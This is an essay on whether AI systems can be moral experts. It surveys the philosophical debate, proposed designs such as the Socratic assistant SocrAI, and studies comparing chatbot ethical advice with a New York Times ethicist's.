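# Artificial Moral Experts: Should People Take Ethical Advice from AI Assistants?

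## What a moral expert is, and whether there are any

People who face a hard moral decision often ask someone else for advice, such as a friend, a priest or a hospital's ethics service. Some advisers seem better at this than others. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued about whether the better ones are moral experts, in roughly the way that a cardiologist is an expert on hearts, or whether nobody can be an expert on morality. In *Artificial moral experts*, Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) extended the debate to machines. They argue that moral experts exist, that people often have ethical reasons to ask them for advice, and that some AI systems could be moral experts, so people would have good reasons to consult those systems too.

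The journal *AI and Ethics* accepted their paper on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language, and it will discuss almost any moral problem with anyone who types one in. The two authors were writing about a Socratic assistant that existed only as a proposal and would question its users without giving verdicts. The first step of their argument has little to do with AI, but the other two steps depend on it, because a machine can't have moral expertise if there is no such thing.

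### Two definitions

Rodríguez-López and Rueda take their general definition of expertise from *Moral Experts, Deference & Disagreement* (Matheson, McElreath and Nobis, 2018). Someone is an expert in a domain, at a given time and relative to a given population, if and only if she has unusually extensive knowledge of the domain and skill in applying it to new questions, compared with others in that population. A village nurse is an expert on wounds among her neighbours but perhaps not among surgeons. The best physician of 1850 would not be an expert today. The definition sets no minimum for how often an expert must be right.

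"Artificial Moral Experts" uses the philosopher Terrance McConnell's 1984 definition of a moral expert. Under this definition, a moral expert either knows how people should act or, failing that, is "capable of helping people see more clearly" what good moral reasons they have, perhaps by asking them questions.

The second half lowers the bar a long way. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. An adviser who meets the first half of the definition knows whether she should. An adviser who meets only the second half may have no idea, but he asks what she once promised her father, and whether she would judge a friend in her position as harshly as she is judging herself. If she comes away seeing her reasons better, he has done what McConnell requires. (So has any patient friend, it seems, because McConnell's wording has no comparison with other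 people in it. To stop the term from covering half the population, one has to read it together with the comparative definition: a moral expert helps *unusually* well.)

In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) draws a similar but sharper distinction. A "strong" moral expert knows the correct moral position and reliably infers the right conclusions from it. A "weak" one knows several positions that might be correct and reliably works out what follows from each. The weak expert can tell you that if distance makes no difference to your duties, you probably owe famine relief much more than you give, but she can't tell you whether distance does make a difference. McConnell's helper falls somewhere between the two, since helping people see *good* moral reasons requires some ability to tell good reasons from bad ones. Rodríguez-López and Rueda don't mention this, though it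 affects how much their replies to the sceptics can establish.

### Kinds of moral expertise

The best-known case for moral experts is a very short one, by Peter Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*. He imagines wondering whether it is right to eat meat. To decide well he needs facts about how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and what a vegetarian diet does to human health and the world's food supply. He then has to combine these facts with whatever moral views he holds, and watch that his own liking for meat doesn't bias the result. None of this is easy, and someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has ample time should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who doesn't. Singer thought it would be surprising if moral philosophers did not come out ahead. (Mintz-Woo objects to the part about time. A strong chess player sees more in a position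 *and* sees it faster; time helps people to become experts, but having it is not a mark of being one.)

Rodríguez-López and Rueda call Singer's model "intellectualist", a label they take from Jones and Schroeter's survey of the field, *Moral expertise* (2012). The model's main rival comes from virtue theory, in which the expert's central skill is perception. She has learned through long practice to notice which features of a situation matter morally. A ward nurse, for example, might see that an old man is agreeing to surgery only to please his son, even if she has never read any ethics.

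Other distinctions cut across this one. The bioethicists Arthur Caplan and Françoise Baylis, as Rodríguez-López and Rueda report them, separate having moral expertise from being a moral expert. A lecturer who can explain every theory of informed consent but is useless at the bedside of a frightened family knows *that* various things are so, but lacks the know-*how* that a moral expert also needs. Julia Driver distinguishes three kinds of expert. The expert judge arrives at true moral judgements more often than others, as your most level-headed friend might. The expert practitioner acts well more often, as might a neighbour who looks after everyone on the street. The expert analyst has unusual insight into what morality is, as a professor of metaethics might without being either of the other two. The philosopher Cholbi, restating Driver's scheme, aptly compares expertise in language, since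 many fluent speakers can't state a single rule of grammar and some grammarians speak badly.

The second half of McConnell's definition describes someone who is good at helping other people think. That person is closer to a good teacher than to any of Driver's three experts.

### No objectivity, no experts

Rodríguez-López and Rueda answer four objections, which have different targets. In *Skepticism and Pluralism on Ethics Expertise*, Almassi (2019) distinguishes between doubting that ethics expertise exists, doubting that anyone can know who has it, and holding that we should not treat anyone as having it. Only doubt about whether it exists directly threatens the first step of the argument.

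According to the objection from objectivity, there are no moral experts because expertise consists in objective knowledge and there is no objective moral knowledge. Its proponents argue either that there are no moral facts or that moral judgements merely express feelings (emotivism). Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that this begs the question against moral realists, who think there are moral facts. They add that subjective judgements can still be better or worse, as in film or music criticism. They also cite economists and genetic counsellors as experts who work with probabilities and value judgements, and from whom we expect well-reasoned answers more than truth.

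The charge of begging the question achieves little, since a realist who simply assumes the opposite begs the question too. The film-criticism reply is much better. *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* says that moral expertise requires only that people can be mistaken about moral claims and that some claims are sounder than others, and most theories of what morality is allow for both. Singer had already noted that few philosophers hold the crude emotivism on which anyone's moral views are as good as anyone else's. Even Archard (2011), who is sceptical of moral expertise, rejects the objection from objectivity in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*.

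To support their appeal to economists, Rodríguez-López and Rueda cite the idea that moral experts need not have true judgements as long as they can justify them coherently. However, a clever defender of slavery could meet that standard. Coherence may be enough for someone who helps others to reason, but it does not support the claim that anyone *knows* what people ought to do.

### Disagreement among philosophers

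Moral philosophers disagree about abortion, eating animals, and how much the rich owe the poor. Neither Archard nor his opponents thought this disagreement counted against philosophers' expertise. Cross (2015) tries to revive the objection in *Moral Philosophy, Moral Expertise, and the Argument from Disagreement*. He argues that on many practical issues, philosophers with roughly equal credentials on that very issue hold opposing views, and that non-philosophers have no good reason to defer to them on those issues.

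Rodríguez-López and Rueda think people exaggerate disagreement in ethics. Different moral theories often lead to the same conclusion, and many disputes are more about facts than values. They say ethics is no more divided than other fields, and that there is wide agreement on some points, such as that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong. Where experts do disagree, people can consult several, as they do with doctors and lawyers.

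This is the weakest of their replies. Laypeople already agree that gratuitous suffering is wrong, so they don't need an expert to tell them. They say themselves that people need moral advice when rules conflict or when a topic is new or controversial, which is where philosophers are most likely to disagree. It also isn't obvious that these disagreements are mainly factual. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes medical ethicists as disagreeing about particular cases, general principles and even whole ethical frameworks. A second medical opinion helps because there is a fact about what is wrong with the patient and the two doctors can order another scan, but there may be no similar way to settle conflicting opinions on euthanasia.

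Still, Cross argues only against deferring to philosophers' views. Someone who consults two philosophers about euthanasia and hears two good sets of reasons has gained something even if she defers to neither. His argument seriously weakens the claim that laypeople can simply adopt philosophers' verdicts, but it hardly affects the claim that philosophers can help them think.

### "We are all moral experts"

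Archard has a different reason for doubt, which he considers better. He argues that experts must command knowledge that other people don't. But ordinary people command common-sense morality, the basic precepts by which they run their lives, and modern moral philosophy treats even highly developed theories as ultimately resting on those precepts. So philosophers don't have a command of moral judgement that other people lack. Christopher Cowley, another sceptic, puts it more briefly when he writes that "we are all ethical experts, and so effectively none of us are."

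Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that critics have contested the link between moral philosophy and common sense, citing Gordon's *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard* (2014). They add that even if all of us must make moral judgements, some of us are better at it. That is probably true, but as they state it, it comes closer to denying Archard's conclusion than to arguing against it.

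One way to supply the argument is to give up the premise that expertise is exclusive. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) do this in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, using a theory from the sociology of science. They compare moral judgement to speaking English, which is a real expertise, hard to acquire and full of unwritten rules, though nearly everyone in Britain has it. There are also specialist moral skills, such as the judgement people develop over years on ethics committees, whether or not they are philosophers. Rodríguez-López and Rueda can't easily argue this way, because they accept Archard's premise. They too call expertise "exclusionary and restricted", and the definition they borrow from Matheson and colleagues is comparative.

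Defenders of moral expertise would do better to deny that a shared foundation means equal skill. Every shopkeeper can do the addition that accountancy rests on, but accountants are still experts. Singer replies in a similar way to Gilbert Ryle, who had said that an honest man is not an expert at anything. Being honest or charitable is usually simple, but Singer imagines a rich man who overpays someone by mistake. Honesty calls for telling him, and charity for sending the surplus to the hungry, so knowing both precepts doesn't settle what to do. Archard could respond that people can reject a moral expert's conclusion because it conflicts with common sense, whereas a shopkeeper can't overrule an accountant. Perhaps so, but that limits how far an expert may stray from common sense, and she may still be much better than most people at working within it. Archard himself allows that philosophers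 may have a limited expertise, since they alone can fully develop a set of moral judgements.

Philosophers who do this work also seem ambivalent about whether they are experts. In the interviews in *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, committee members with a background in ethics did not regard themselves as ethics experts, apparently because they took an expert to be someone who knows better than others what is right. But they broadly agreed that their training gave them something useful to contribute, so they saw themselves as meeting much of the second half of McConnell's definition, though not the first.

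### Autonomy and democracy

The last objection is that people shouldn't defer to moral experts, even if moral experts exist. Every adult has the capacity to lead a moral life. Liberal societies value people making their own moral judgements, and someone who lives by an expert's judgements isn't making her own. Archard appeals to democracy as well as autonomy, and concludes that philosophers should not *want* other people to defer to them.

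Rodríguez-López and Rueda answer that a person who consults a moral expert keeps her autonomy, just as a patient who consults a doctor does, because she chooses whom to ask and whether to follow the advice. This is more than enough to answer the claim that moral experts can't exist, since the objection never supported that claim. But the parallel with patients is looser than they suggest. A doctor typically advises on means (this drug will lower your blood pressure) and leaves the patient to decide what she wants from her life. A moral adviser who gives verdicts advises on what the doctor leaves to the patient. The reply also deals only with individual choice, so it doesn't address Archard's worry that citizens of a democracy need practice in moral judgement to govern themselves.

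The position survives because Archard objects to so little of it. In a passage that Priaulx and colleagues quote, he wants philosophers to advise and "coach" other people, so that they "come to see why the better judgment is a better judgment". This role is very close to that of the helper McConnell describes. Priaulx and colleagues conclude that Archard differs little in substance from the defenders of moral expertise, and on this point they seem to be right.

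### The comparison with medicine and economics

In three of their four replies, Rodríguez-López and Rueda compare moral experts with other professionals, and they say that moral experts are no more controversial than experts in economics, healthcare, architecture or fitness. But those fields have tests of success that people can apply without first agreeing about the matter in dispute, such as whether a patient recovers or a bridge stands. Economics is a harder case, because economists can argue for decades about whether a policy worked, but their inflation forecasts can still be checked against actual inflation. Ethics has no comparable test. They suggest judging moral experts by how often they answer moral questions correctly, or by how well the people who took their advice are doing, but applying either test requires moral judgement.

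Experts in most fields become good through feedback. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, infer that moral expertise is unlikely to reach a high standard where accurate feedback is missing, because people can't correct mistakes they don't know about. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues instead that philosophers get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. They do get a lot, but it comes mostly from other philosophers, who can share their mistakes. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested how irrelevant factors sway moral philosophers' verdicts on imaginary cases, and they call the question of philosophers' intuitive expertise "anything but settled".

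So the comparison fails for verdicts but holds up better for the skills that go into them. Jones and Schroeter argue that doubts about moral expertise look stronger than they are because the debate has focused on overall judgements of right and wrong, when real moral expertise has many parts and usually covers a limited domain. Some of those parts can be tested. Colleagues can check whether an argument contradicts itself, and people can see later whether an adviser foresaw whom a decision would hurt.

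Rodríguez-López and Rueda admit that the case for moral experts consists of little more than replies to objections. *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar, 2021) offers a positive argument that doesn't require testing outcomes. Someone deciding how much to give to charity may gather facts, look for bias, consider similar cases and talk to people she respects. She does this because she expects her later self to judge more accurately than she does now; otherwise the effort would be pointless. She should become more reliable still with the advantages of a moral philosopher: much more time, the best that others have written on the question, the training to assess it, and colleagues who will attack her conclusions.

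The argument assumes, without an outcome test to confirm it, that each of these steps brings her closer to the truth. But rejecting that assumption altogether means holding that thinking a moral question over does no good, and hardly anyone lives as if that were true. Lohmar claims only that philosophers do significantly better than the average person, not that they are as reliable as engineers or doctors. That is enough for expertise in the comparative sense, and it makes it very plausible that some people help others reason unusually well. It gives us much less reason to trust any one philosopher's verdict on a question that divides the profession.

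Rodríguez-López and Rueda conclude that moral experts exist, since none of the objections is decisive. They also require a moral expert to have understanding, which neither half of McConnell's definition mentions. An expert must grasp how the facts and reasons in a case fit together, as well as hold true beliefs about it.

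## Whether an AI system can be a moral expert

Philosophers had already outlined several kinds of artificial moral advisors, which are AI systems that help people make moral decisions. Rodríguez-López and Rueda chose the kind that gives the least advice in the ordinary sense.

### Three designs

The designs come from a debate about moral enhancement, the project of making people morally better by technical means. Some philosophers had proposed drugs or brain stimulation. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think AI would be safer than these, as long as it doesn't take over people's moral decisions. They reject "exhaustive enhancement", in which a machine makes those decisions and people obey it, either through a brain implant or because disobedience brings penalties.

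In 2015 Savulescu and Maslen proposed a system that lets users pick moral values from a list and rank them, then recommends whatever fits the ranking. In 2018 Giubilini and Savulescu proposed the Artificial Moral Advisor, which borrows Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal observer, an imaginary person who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is impartial, calm and consistent. The advisor works out what such an observer would recommend if it shared the user's values. The user sets those values by choosing a version of the system, so a Catholic who is unsure how her faith applies to a case could use one designed by Catholic experts. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggested training a large language model on a person's writings, so that it could infer her values and keep up as they change.

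Lara and Deckers object that the first two designs leave the user too passive. Once she has entered her values, she only has to accept or refuse the result, without needing to follow the reasoning. If the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before. Nothing prompts her to question her values either. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their system might encourage deference more than reflection.

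The Socratic assistant starts with no list of values. The user proposes an answer, the assistant questions it, and the user decides. Lara (2021) named this assistant SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. Lara and Deckers compare the assistant to a midwife, as Plato compared Socrates to one.

### One dilemma, two advisers

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, a nurse, asks her old manager Daniel for a reference. She was the best nurse he ever had, but three years ago she drank before a shift and gave a patient the wrong dose. The patient recovered. Ruth went into treatment and says she hasn't had a drink since. The form doesn't ask about incidents, and Daniel is inclined not to mention this one.

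Suppose Daniel consults the Catholic version of the Artificial Moral Advisor. It uses the facts to work out what a fully informed, impartial observer with Catholic values would favour. It might recommend that he tell Ruth he has to disclose the error, then disclose it along with her recovery. A version designed by utilitarians might base its advice solely on how often nurses like Ruth relapse, and recommend something else. Either way, Daniel gets an answer that he can accept or reject.

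With SocrAI, he has to give his own answer first. He says he will leave the incident out because Ruth has recovered and deserves another chance. Lara and Deckers give their assistant six functions, and each could apply here.

The assistant provides *empirical support* by checking his factual premises against the evidence, such as his belief that three years without a drink means the danger has passed. If the data contradict him, the assistant requires him to revise his judgement.

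It improves *conceptual clarity*. Daniel says that leaving something out isn't lying, so the assistant asks what he means by lying and points out that other people use the word differently. It would get this knowledge from dictionaries, records of usage and the ethics experts who helped configure it.

It checks Daniel's logic for fallacies and contradictions. Last year he was furious with a manager who hid a similar record from him, so how is this case different?

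It tests the *ethical plausibility* of his view by telling him what the main moral theories imply about candour towards third parties, and by warning him if he strays far from common sense or the law.

The AI assistant makes its user aware of his personal limits. Sensors show that he has slept four hours, which isn't the best condition for making an important decision.

Finally, it advises him on *how to carry out his decision*. If he chooses to disclose, he might ring Ruth first, and the assistant can help him foresee how different wordings would affect her.

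Lara later added a seventh function, which would use virtual reality to let Daniel take the place of Ruth or a patient on her ward. Lara wants this to show him how they think and feel without pushing him to sympathise. Similarly, SocrAI would have no face and would not imitate emotions, because users might become attached to it.

### The argument for an artificial expert

Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that SocrAI meets both of the definitions of an expert that they use. For McConnell, it is enough to help people see their moral reasons, which is SocrAI's purpose. Matheson and colleagues require knowledge and skill. SocrAI would have access to the relevant facts and arguments, and could apply them to whatever problem a user brought.

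Supporters of a dialogue-based system prefer it to its rivals for two reasons. First, dialogue keeps the user active, so she makes the decision herself. Second, the system is axiologically neutral, meaning it takes no side on which moral values are correct, so it respects users who hold different ones. They think these features also overcome the objections based on autonomy and moral disagreement.

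Lara and Deckers never called their assistant a moral expert. Rodríguez-López and Rueda attribute this to a wish to distance it from artificial counsellors, and say that Lara confirmed this to them. But Lara had come close when he wrote that users would have to "debate with an expert". Rodríguez-López and Rueda also had a stake in the design. Their work was supported by grants for research on moral enhancement through AI, including one for a project on "a virtual Socratic assistant", and Rueda was at Lara's university. That doesn't count against their argument, but it may help to explain why they spend only one paragraph criticizing the rival designs.

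A more serious weakness is that SocrAI is imaginary and meets the definitions largely because its inventors described it as asking good questions. The argument shows that an artificial moral expert is conceivable, but whether any actual system helps people *unusually* well has to be tested, and Rodríguez-López and Rueda leave the engineering to a footnote. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) later compared language models in different adviser roles and found that the Socratic one did very well on reasoning but lacked emotional attunement. Lara wanted an unemotional assistant and might not mind this, but someone making a decision at a parent's deathbed probably would. The paper recommended a different role as the default, the "Virtue Exemplar", which gave more balanced support.

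They also do not address the first half of McConnell's definition, under which an expert *knows* what people ought to do. Someone might claim such knowledge for systems like Delphi, which learn from large numbers of ordinary people's moral judgements. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* sets out the argument for this before criticising it. Image-recognition systems also learn from labels that ordinary people supply, yet they can beat any human at reading a blurry picture, so perhaps a system that has learned from enough moral judgements could beat any human at judging hard moral cases. But this works only if enough of the labels are correct. We can check the label on a picture by looking at the object itself, but we have no such check for moral judgements. Moral judgements also vary between cultures, as Lara and Deckers point out, citing an experiment that asked over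 two million people whom a driverless car should spare.

### Does an expert have to understand?

Rodríguez-López and Rueda require experts to have understanding, a requirement that is hard to apply to SocrAI. They allow that perhaps only persons can "grasp" or "see" anything, but don't take a position. In a footnote, they concede that talk of a machine's "deep understanding" may seem wrong to philosophers impressed by John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese but follows rules for matching symbols, and so produces replies that pass for a native speaker's. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think what matters is that SocrAI can point out an ambiguity or a fault in our reasoning and so help *us* to understand.

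If people need understanding to be moral experts but machines don't, the definition has changed, because understanding is no longer a requirement of expertise itself. If people don't need it either, a temp who reads an ethicist's questions off a card is a moral expert as long as those questions happen to suit the case.

The card stops working when a caller brings a problem that its author didn't foresee. This suggests that we require understanding because an adviser who understands can handle cases nobody prepared her for. We could test a machine for the same ability by changing one fact in Daniel's story, so that Ruth is applying for a desk job, and seeing whether the machine drops the questions about patients. A system that passed many such tests would have most of what we want from an expert's understanding, whatever Searle would say about its inner workings. Rodríguez-López and Rueda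 would do better to require this ability than to say that it makes no difference whether the system understands.

Lara and Deckers invented SocrAI, yet they doubt that a computer could qualify as a moral expert. To argue that machines can't make moral decisions, they imagine a man called Geoff, who has always eaten mussels and finds an unknown animal on a beach that looks like one. Geoff might notice that the animal was communicating with him, and spare it. They argue that a computer relies on parameters that someone fixed in advance, and lacks the emotional sensitivity to register that something new matters. They know of no computer that has any sensitivity to people's moral interests.

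But a Socratic questioner needs this sensitivity almost as much as a judge does. It has to identify the patients as important before it can ask Daniel about them. If Lara and Deckers are right about machines, SocrAI will ask poor questions in unfamiliar situations, which is where people most need help. Their claim about fixed parameters now looks dated, because nobody gives a language model a list of the features that matter in each case. Their claim about emotion is harder to assess, though it isn't obvious that noticing a morally important fact requires feeling anything about it.

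An adviser also doesn't need everything a moral agent needs. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes knowing which reasons support which actions from being disposed to act on them, and points out that people can have either without the other. Advice draws mainly on the knowledge. Rodríguez-López and Rueda are therefore justified in saying, in the same footnote, that a machine might give moral advice even if it can't act morally.

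### How neutral the questions are

Rodríguez-López and Rueda use "neutrality" to mean that the technology takes no position on what is right, not that it is free of values. Yet Lara says that SocrAI would "itself make ethical judgements" about users' answers, assessing whether they are empirically, conceptually, logically and ethically rigorous.

The first problem is with ethical rigour. One of Lara and Deckers' sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" In a slave-owning society, an abolitionist would have heard that question constantly and a slave-owner hardly ever. Lara and Deckers say that the system shouldn't be biased towards common sense, only make users aware of it. But if the system questions one side more, it favours the other, even if it never states a conclusion. This should worry them, since they use slavery themselves to show how a machine in charge of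 morality could prevent moral progress.

The test of logic isn't neutral either. If a user justifies one act by the happiness of all and another by respect for persons, the assistant should press him for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. Many philosophers think that no such criterion exists and that basic values sometimes conflict. Lara and Deckers also hold that someone who sees nothing good in consistency makes no logical error, so by their own account the demand for consistency rests on a value judgement. Lara goes further and requires moral values to be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's interests. A mother who thinks she owes more to her own children could fairly question that requirement.

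Lara's best defence is that these standards are procedural. They rule out positions that rest on false factual claims or muddled concepts, but allow several views that no one can reconcile. A good teacher applies much the same standards, and most users would accept them if asked. But an assistant built this way is committed to a few widely shared values, so it is less neutral than Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest when they say that it privileges no substantive position.

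In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) reject the idea of AI as an oracle with the right answers, because it presumes that we already know many things we are still working out. They propose replacing the single neutral voice with several AI interlocutors, each with a point of view that comes from training in a different wisdom tradition. A Stoic interlocutor might ask Daniel which parts of the outcome are up to him, while a Confucian one might ask what he owes Ruth as her former superior. Daniel would know which tradition each question came from. He would also hear from traditions he hadn't chosen, unlike a user of the Artificial Moral Advisor who picks the Catholic version and stays with it.

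Somebody still has to select the traditions and decide what counts as a faithful Stoic, and those choices can introduce bias. But that bias is easier to spot than a slant in the questions asked by an assistant that is supposed to have no views. An essay published by AI and Faith argues on similar grounds that an AI counsellor should declare its commitments, and mentions Buddhist, Stoic and Christian systems that developers are already building.

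### Experts, textbooks and tea towels

Helping people to see their reasons doesn't seem to be enough to make something a moral expert, because a good ethics textbook can do that. Lara and Deckers describe a program that is little more than an interactive textbook. It presents the true story of Dax Cowart, who suffered terrible burns and demanded that his doctors stop treating him. Users watch interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. The program periodically asks whether the doctors should let him die, then offers material that might change the user's mind. It could easily help people see more clearly, but nobody would call it an expert.

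McConnell's wording alone can't exclude it if we apply the definition to things as well as people. The definition from Matheson and colleagues can, because it requires skill in applying knowledge to new questions. The Cowart program can't help Daniel with his question about Ruth. A system that can examine his particular reasons and find the weak one does something no textbook does.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks this makes no real difference. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. With aggressive treatment, Zack will probably live another ten years in reduced health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces what a panel of ethicists would say, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this shallow, although he sees nothing wrong with relying on an app to work out a mortgage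 or on a mechanic to diagnose a car.

He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference. A sum is the same problem for everyone, so anyone can solve it for me. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, and any remorse will be his, no matter who advised him. The worth of moral advice also depends on who gives it. Some people have "something to say" about a father's death because of how they have lived and how seriously they speak, and words that are profound coming from them can be banal on a tea towel. Machines have not lived lives that could give their words this weight, and they have no faces or bodies that could show whether they mean what they say. So they can be neither wise nor foolish, and at most they can advise us the way a book does.

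However, Adam would be just as shallow if he rang the panel of ethicists and did whatever they told him, so the example doesn't show that the machine is the problem. Gogoshin (2023) changes the story to show this in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*. In the new version, Adam is desperate and short of time, and he turns to Hal, an AI that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Hal bases its advice on Adam's values and his father's, and Adam accepts that the responsibility is still his. Gogoshin expects few of us to blame him. Someone might also read the message on the tea towel, think it over, and decide to live by it without knowing who wrote it.

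This is the best reply to Sparrow, and he partly concedes it. He accepts that anyone can usefully explain a moral theory or a new way of framing a dilemma, because the value of such advice doesn't depend on its source. Most of SocrAI's questions are of this sort. "What would you say to the patient's family?" is a good question for Daniel whoever asks it. Sparrow is more convincing about advice that rests on experience. A nurse who has come back from addiction can tell Daniel what a damning reference did to her, and he has reason to listen because it happened to her. A machine can pass on her account, as the Cowart program does with its interviews, but it can't speak from experience of its own.

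In the later paper *The Testimony Gap* (2025), Sparrow and colleagues argue that if nobody can hold machines responsible for what they produce, this also limits when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief of any kind. This conflicts with his earlier contrast between moral advice and factual claims. If the problem extends to factual claims, moral advice is less special than he suggested, and SocrAI's empirical support faces the same problem.

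### Personal and general advisers

Hal's strength is that it knows Adam, but Queloz (2025) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. In many subjects, truths form a connected system, so a language model can fill gaps and correct mistakes by checking one claim against others. Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that moral and other normative truths are less systematic because values conflict. To that extent, models have less to check claims against, and the person deciding has to judge for herself which value matters more in this case. He adds that we sometimes want a decision to be "ours" more than we want it to be objectively the best.

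Leuenberger (2025) argues in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* that the personal nature of deliberation favours general advisers over personalised ones. In response, Queloz argues in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that both kinds are limited. His premises explain why. Hal, a personalised adviser, knows how Adam has weighed loyalty against the public good in the past, but Adam has never had to decide whether his father lives, and in deciding he partly settles what kind of son he is. A general adviser can list what is at stake for anyone in Adam's position, but if morality isn't a system, the adviser can't derive the right weighting from everything else it has learned.

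One answer is to build a personalised adviser that challenges the user as well as learning from her. Lang (2025) defends this approach, which he calls "co-reasoning", in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. Queloz's reply, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), raises the political worry that personal advisers will lead people to respond to injustice by working on themselves, as when a nurse on dangerously long shifts gets help with becoming more patient. Human counsellors can make that mistake too, but a company whose adviser talks to millions of people could make it on a much larger scale.

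The best reply to Queloz's main argument is that it is an objection to advisers that do the weighing for us. A priest or a friend can't do Adam's weighing for him either, but both can help him do it. SocrAI leaves the weighing to the user by design, so it largely avoids the objection. But its requirement that one ultimate criterion lie behind all of a user's judgements assumes that those judgements form a system, which Queloz doubts. Lara and Deckers could drop that requirement with little loss, and let Daniel say that loyalty and candour both matter and that this time candour matters more.

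## How good the moral advice of present chatbots is

Moral experts aren't licensed as physicians and lawyers are, so someone who wants moral advice needs another way to tell a good adviser from a bad one, whether philosopher or chatbot. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think this problem can be overcome. They point out that everyone has a lot of practice in morality, and that people who aren't experts in reasoning can still recognise a good argument. Their two tests are how often an adviser answers moral questions correctly and how well the people who took the advice are doing, including whether their moral lives have improved.

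A footnote in their paper describes a way to apply the first test without known correct answers, which the test seems to need and nobody has. A man tends to react on the spur of the moment in ways that he himself thinks wrong once he has cooled down. His friend reacts in ways that the man comes to endorse after a couple of days. By the man's own standards, the friend gets moral questions right more often than he does. This version of the test can't catch a prejudice that the two of them share, since both will still hold it after a couple of days, but anyone could easily try it on a chatbot. The best-known studies of chatbots' moral advice use an even easier method and ask readers what they think of the advice as soon as they have read it.

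### What readers prefer

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. The participants rated those by GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, above those by philosophy undergraduates. Two later studies compared AI with a more formidable adviser, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in "The Ethicist", a column in the *New York Times*.

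*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared Appiah's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nine hundred people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and the two as about equally nuanced. In an earlier part of the study, 501 Americans rated the moral explanations of the older GPT-3.5-turbo above those of ordinary people, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes those differences as small.

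GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage, because some of the columns appeared before its training data ended and it could have learned from Appiah's answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the *Times* published after the model's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that readers would not just be comparing writing styles. The readers were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and a panel of ethics academics and clergy, of whom 17 responded. Some readers saw single pieces of advice and rated the two sources about equally. Others saw both answers side by side, unlabelled, and picked the more useful one.

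In this second comparison, people preferred the AI's advice in 57% of choices across all three groups, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quotes 59.6%, which covers only the people recruited online. The experts chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time and the MBA students 51.3%, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Only eleven experts made these choices, so their result is compatible with a clear preference in either direction.

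In the main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 other people into three groups. The first group read the dilemmas without advice and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. The second group read both answers, correctly labelled, and picked Appiah's as more useful 53.2% of the time. The third group read the same answers without labels and picked Appiah's 46.3% of the time.

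Each participant belonged to only one group, so the experiment did not observe anyone warming to AI advice after seeing it, though Meincke and colleagues largely conclude that people do. The first two groups also answered different questions, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the drop. A widower might find a chatbot's letter more useful than a columnist's and still want to hear from a person. The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner, and it suggests that labelling the sources lowered preference for the AI's advice by about seven percentage points. *A moral Turing test* (2026) similarly found that participants agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them.

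In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often once they had read its advice. These were less emotional questions, such as whether you may move unattended beach gear. Appiah had said plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. That is only four cases, but if readers like to be told what to do, they may have a low opinion of a Socratic assistant that never tells them.

### Why being preferred isn't being right

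None of these studies applies either of the two tests. They measure whether readers like the advice, which says something about its correctness only if readers can tell correct advice when they see it. Meincke and colleagues nevertheless treat it as established that AI can give ethical advice of expert quality, and think the central question is now whether people will trust it. (Terwiesch says that he has stopped reading "The Ethicist", since he might as well ask ChatGPT.)

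In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it "wrongheaded" to assume that crowd workers who casually read a case judge it more reliably than Appiah does. A hurried reader might reject Appiah's answer because he had noticed something she missed. This objection has less force against the panel of academics and clergy, who think about such problems for a living. They evidently found no flaws in GPT-4's advice glaring enough to rate it far below Appiah's, but the panel was too small to show much more than that.

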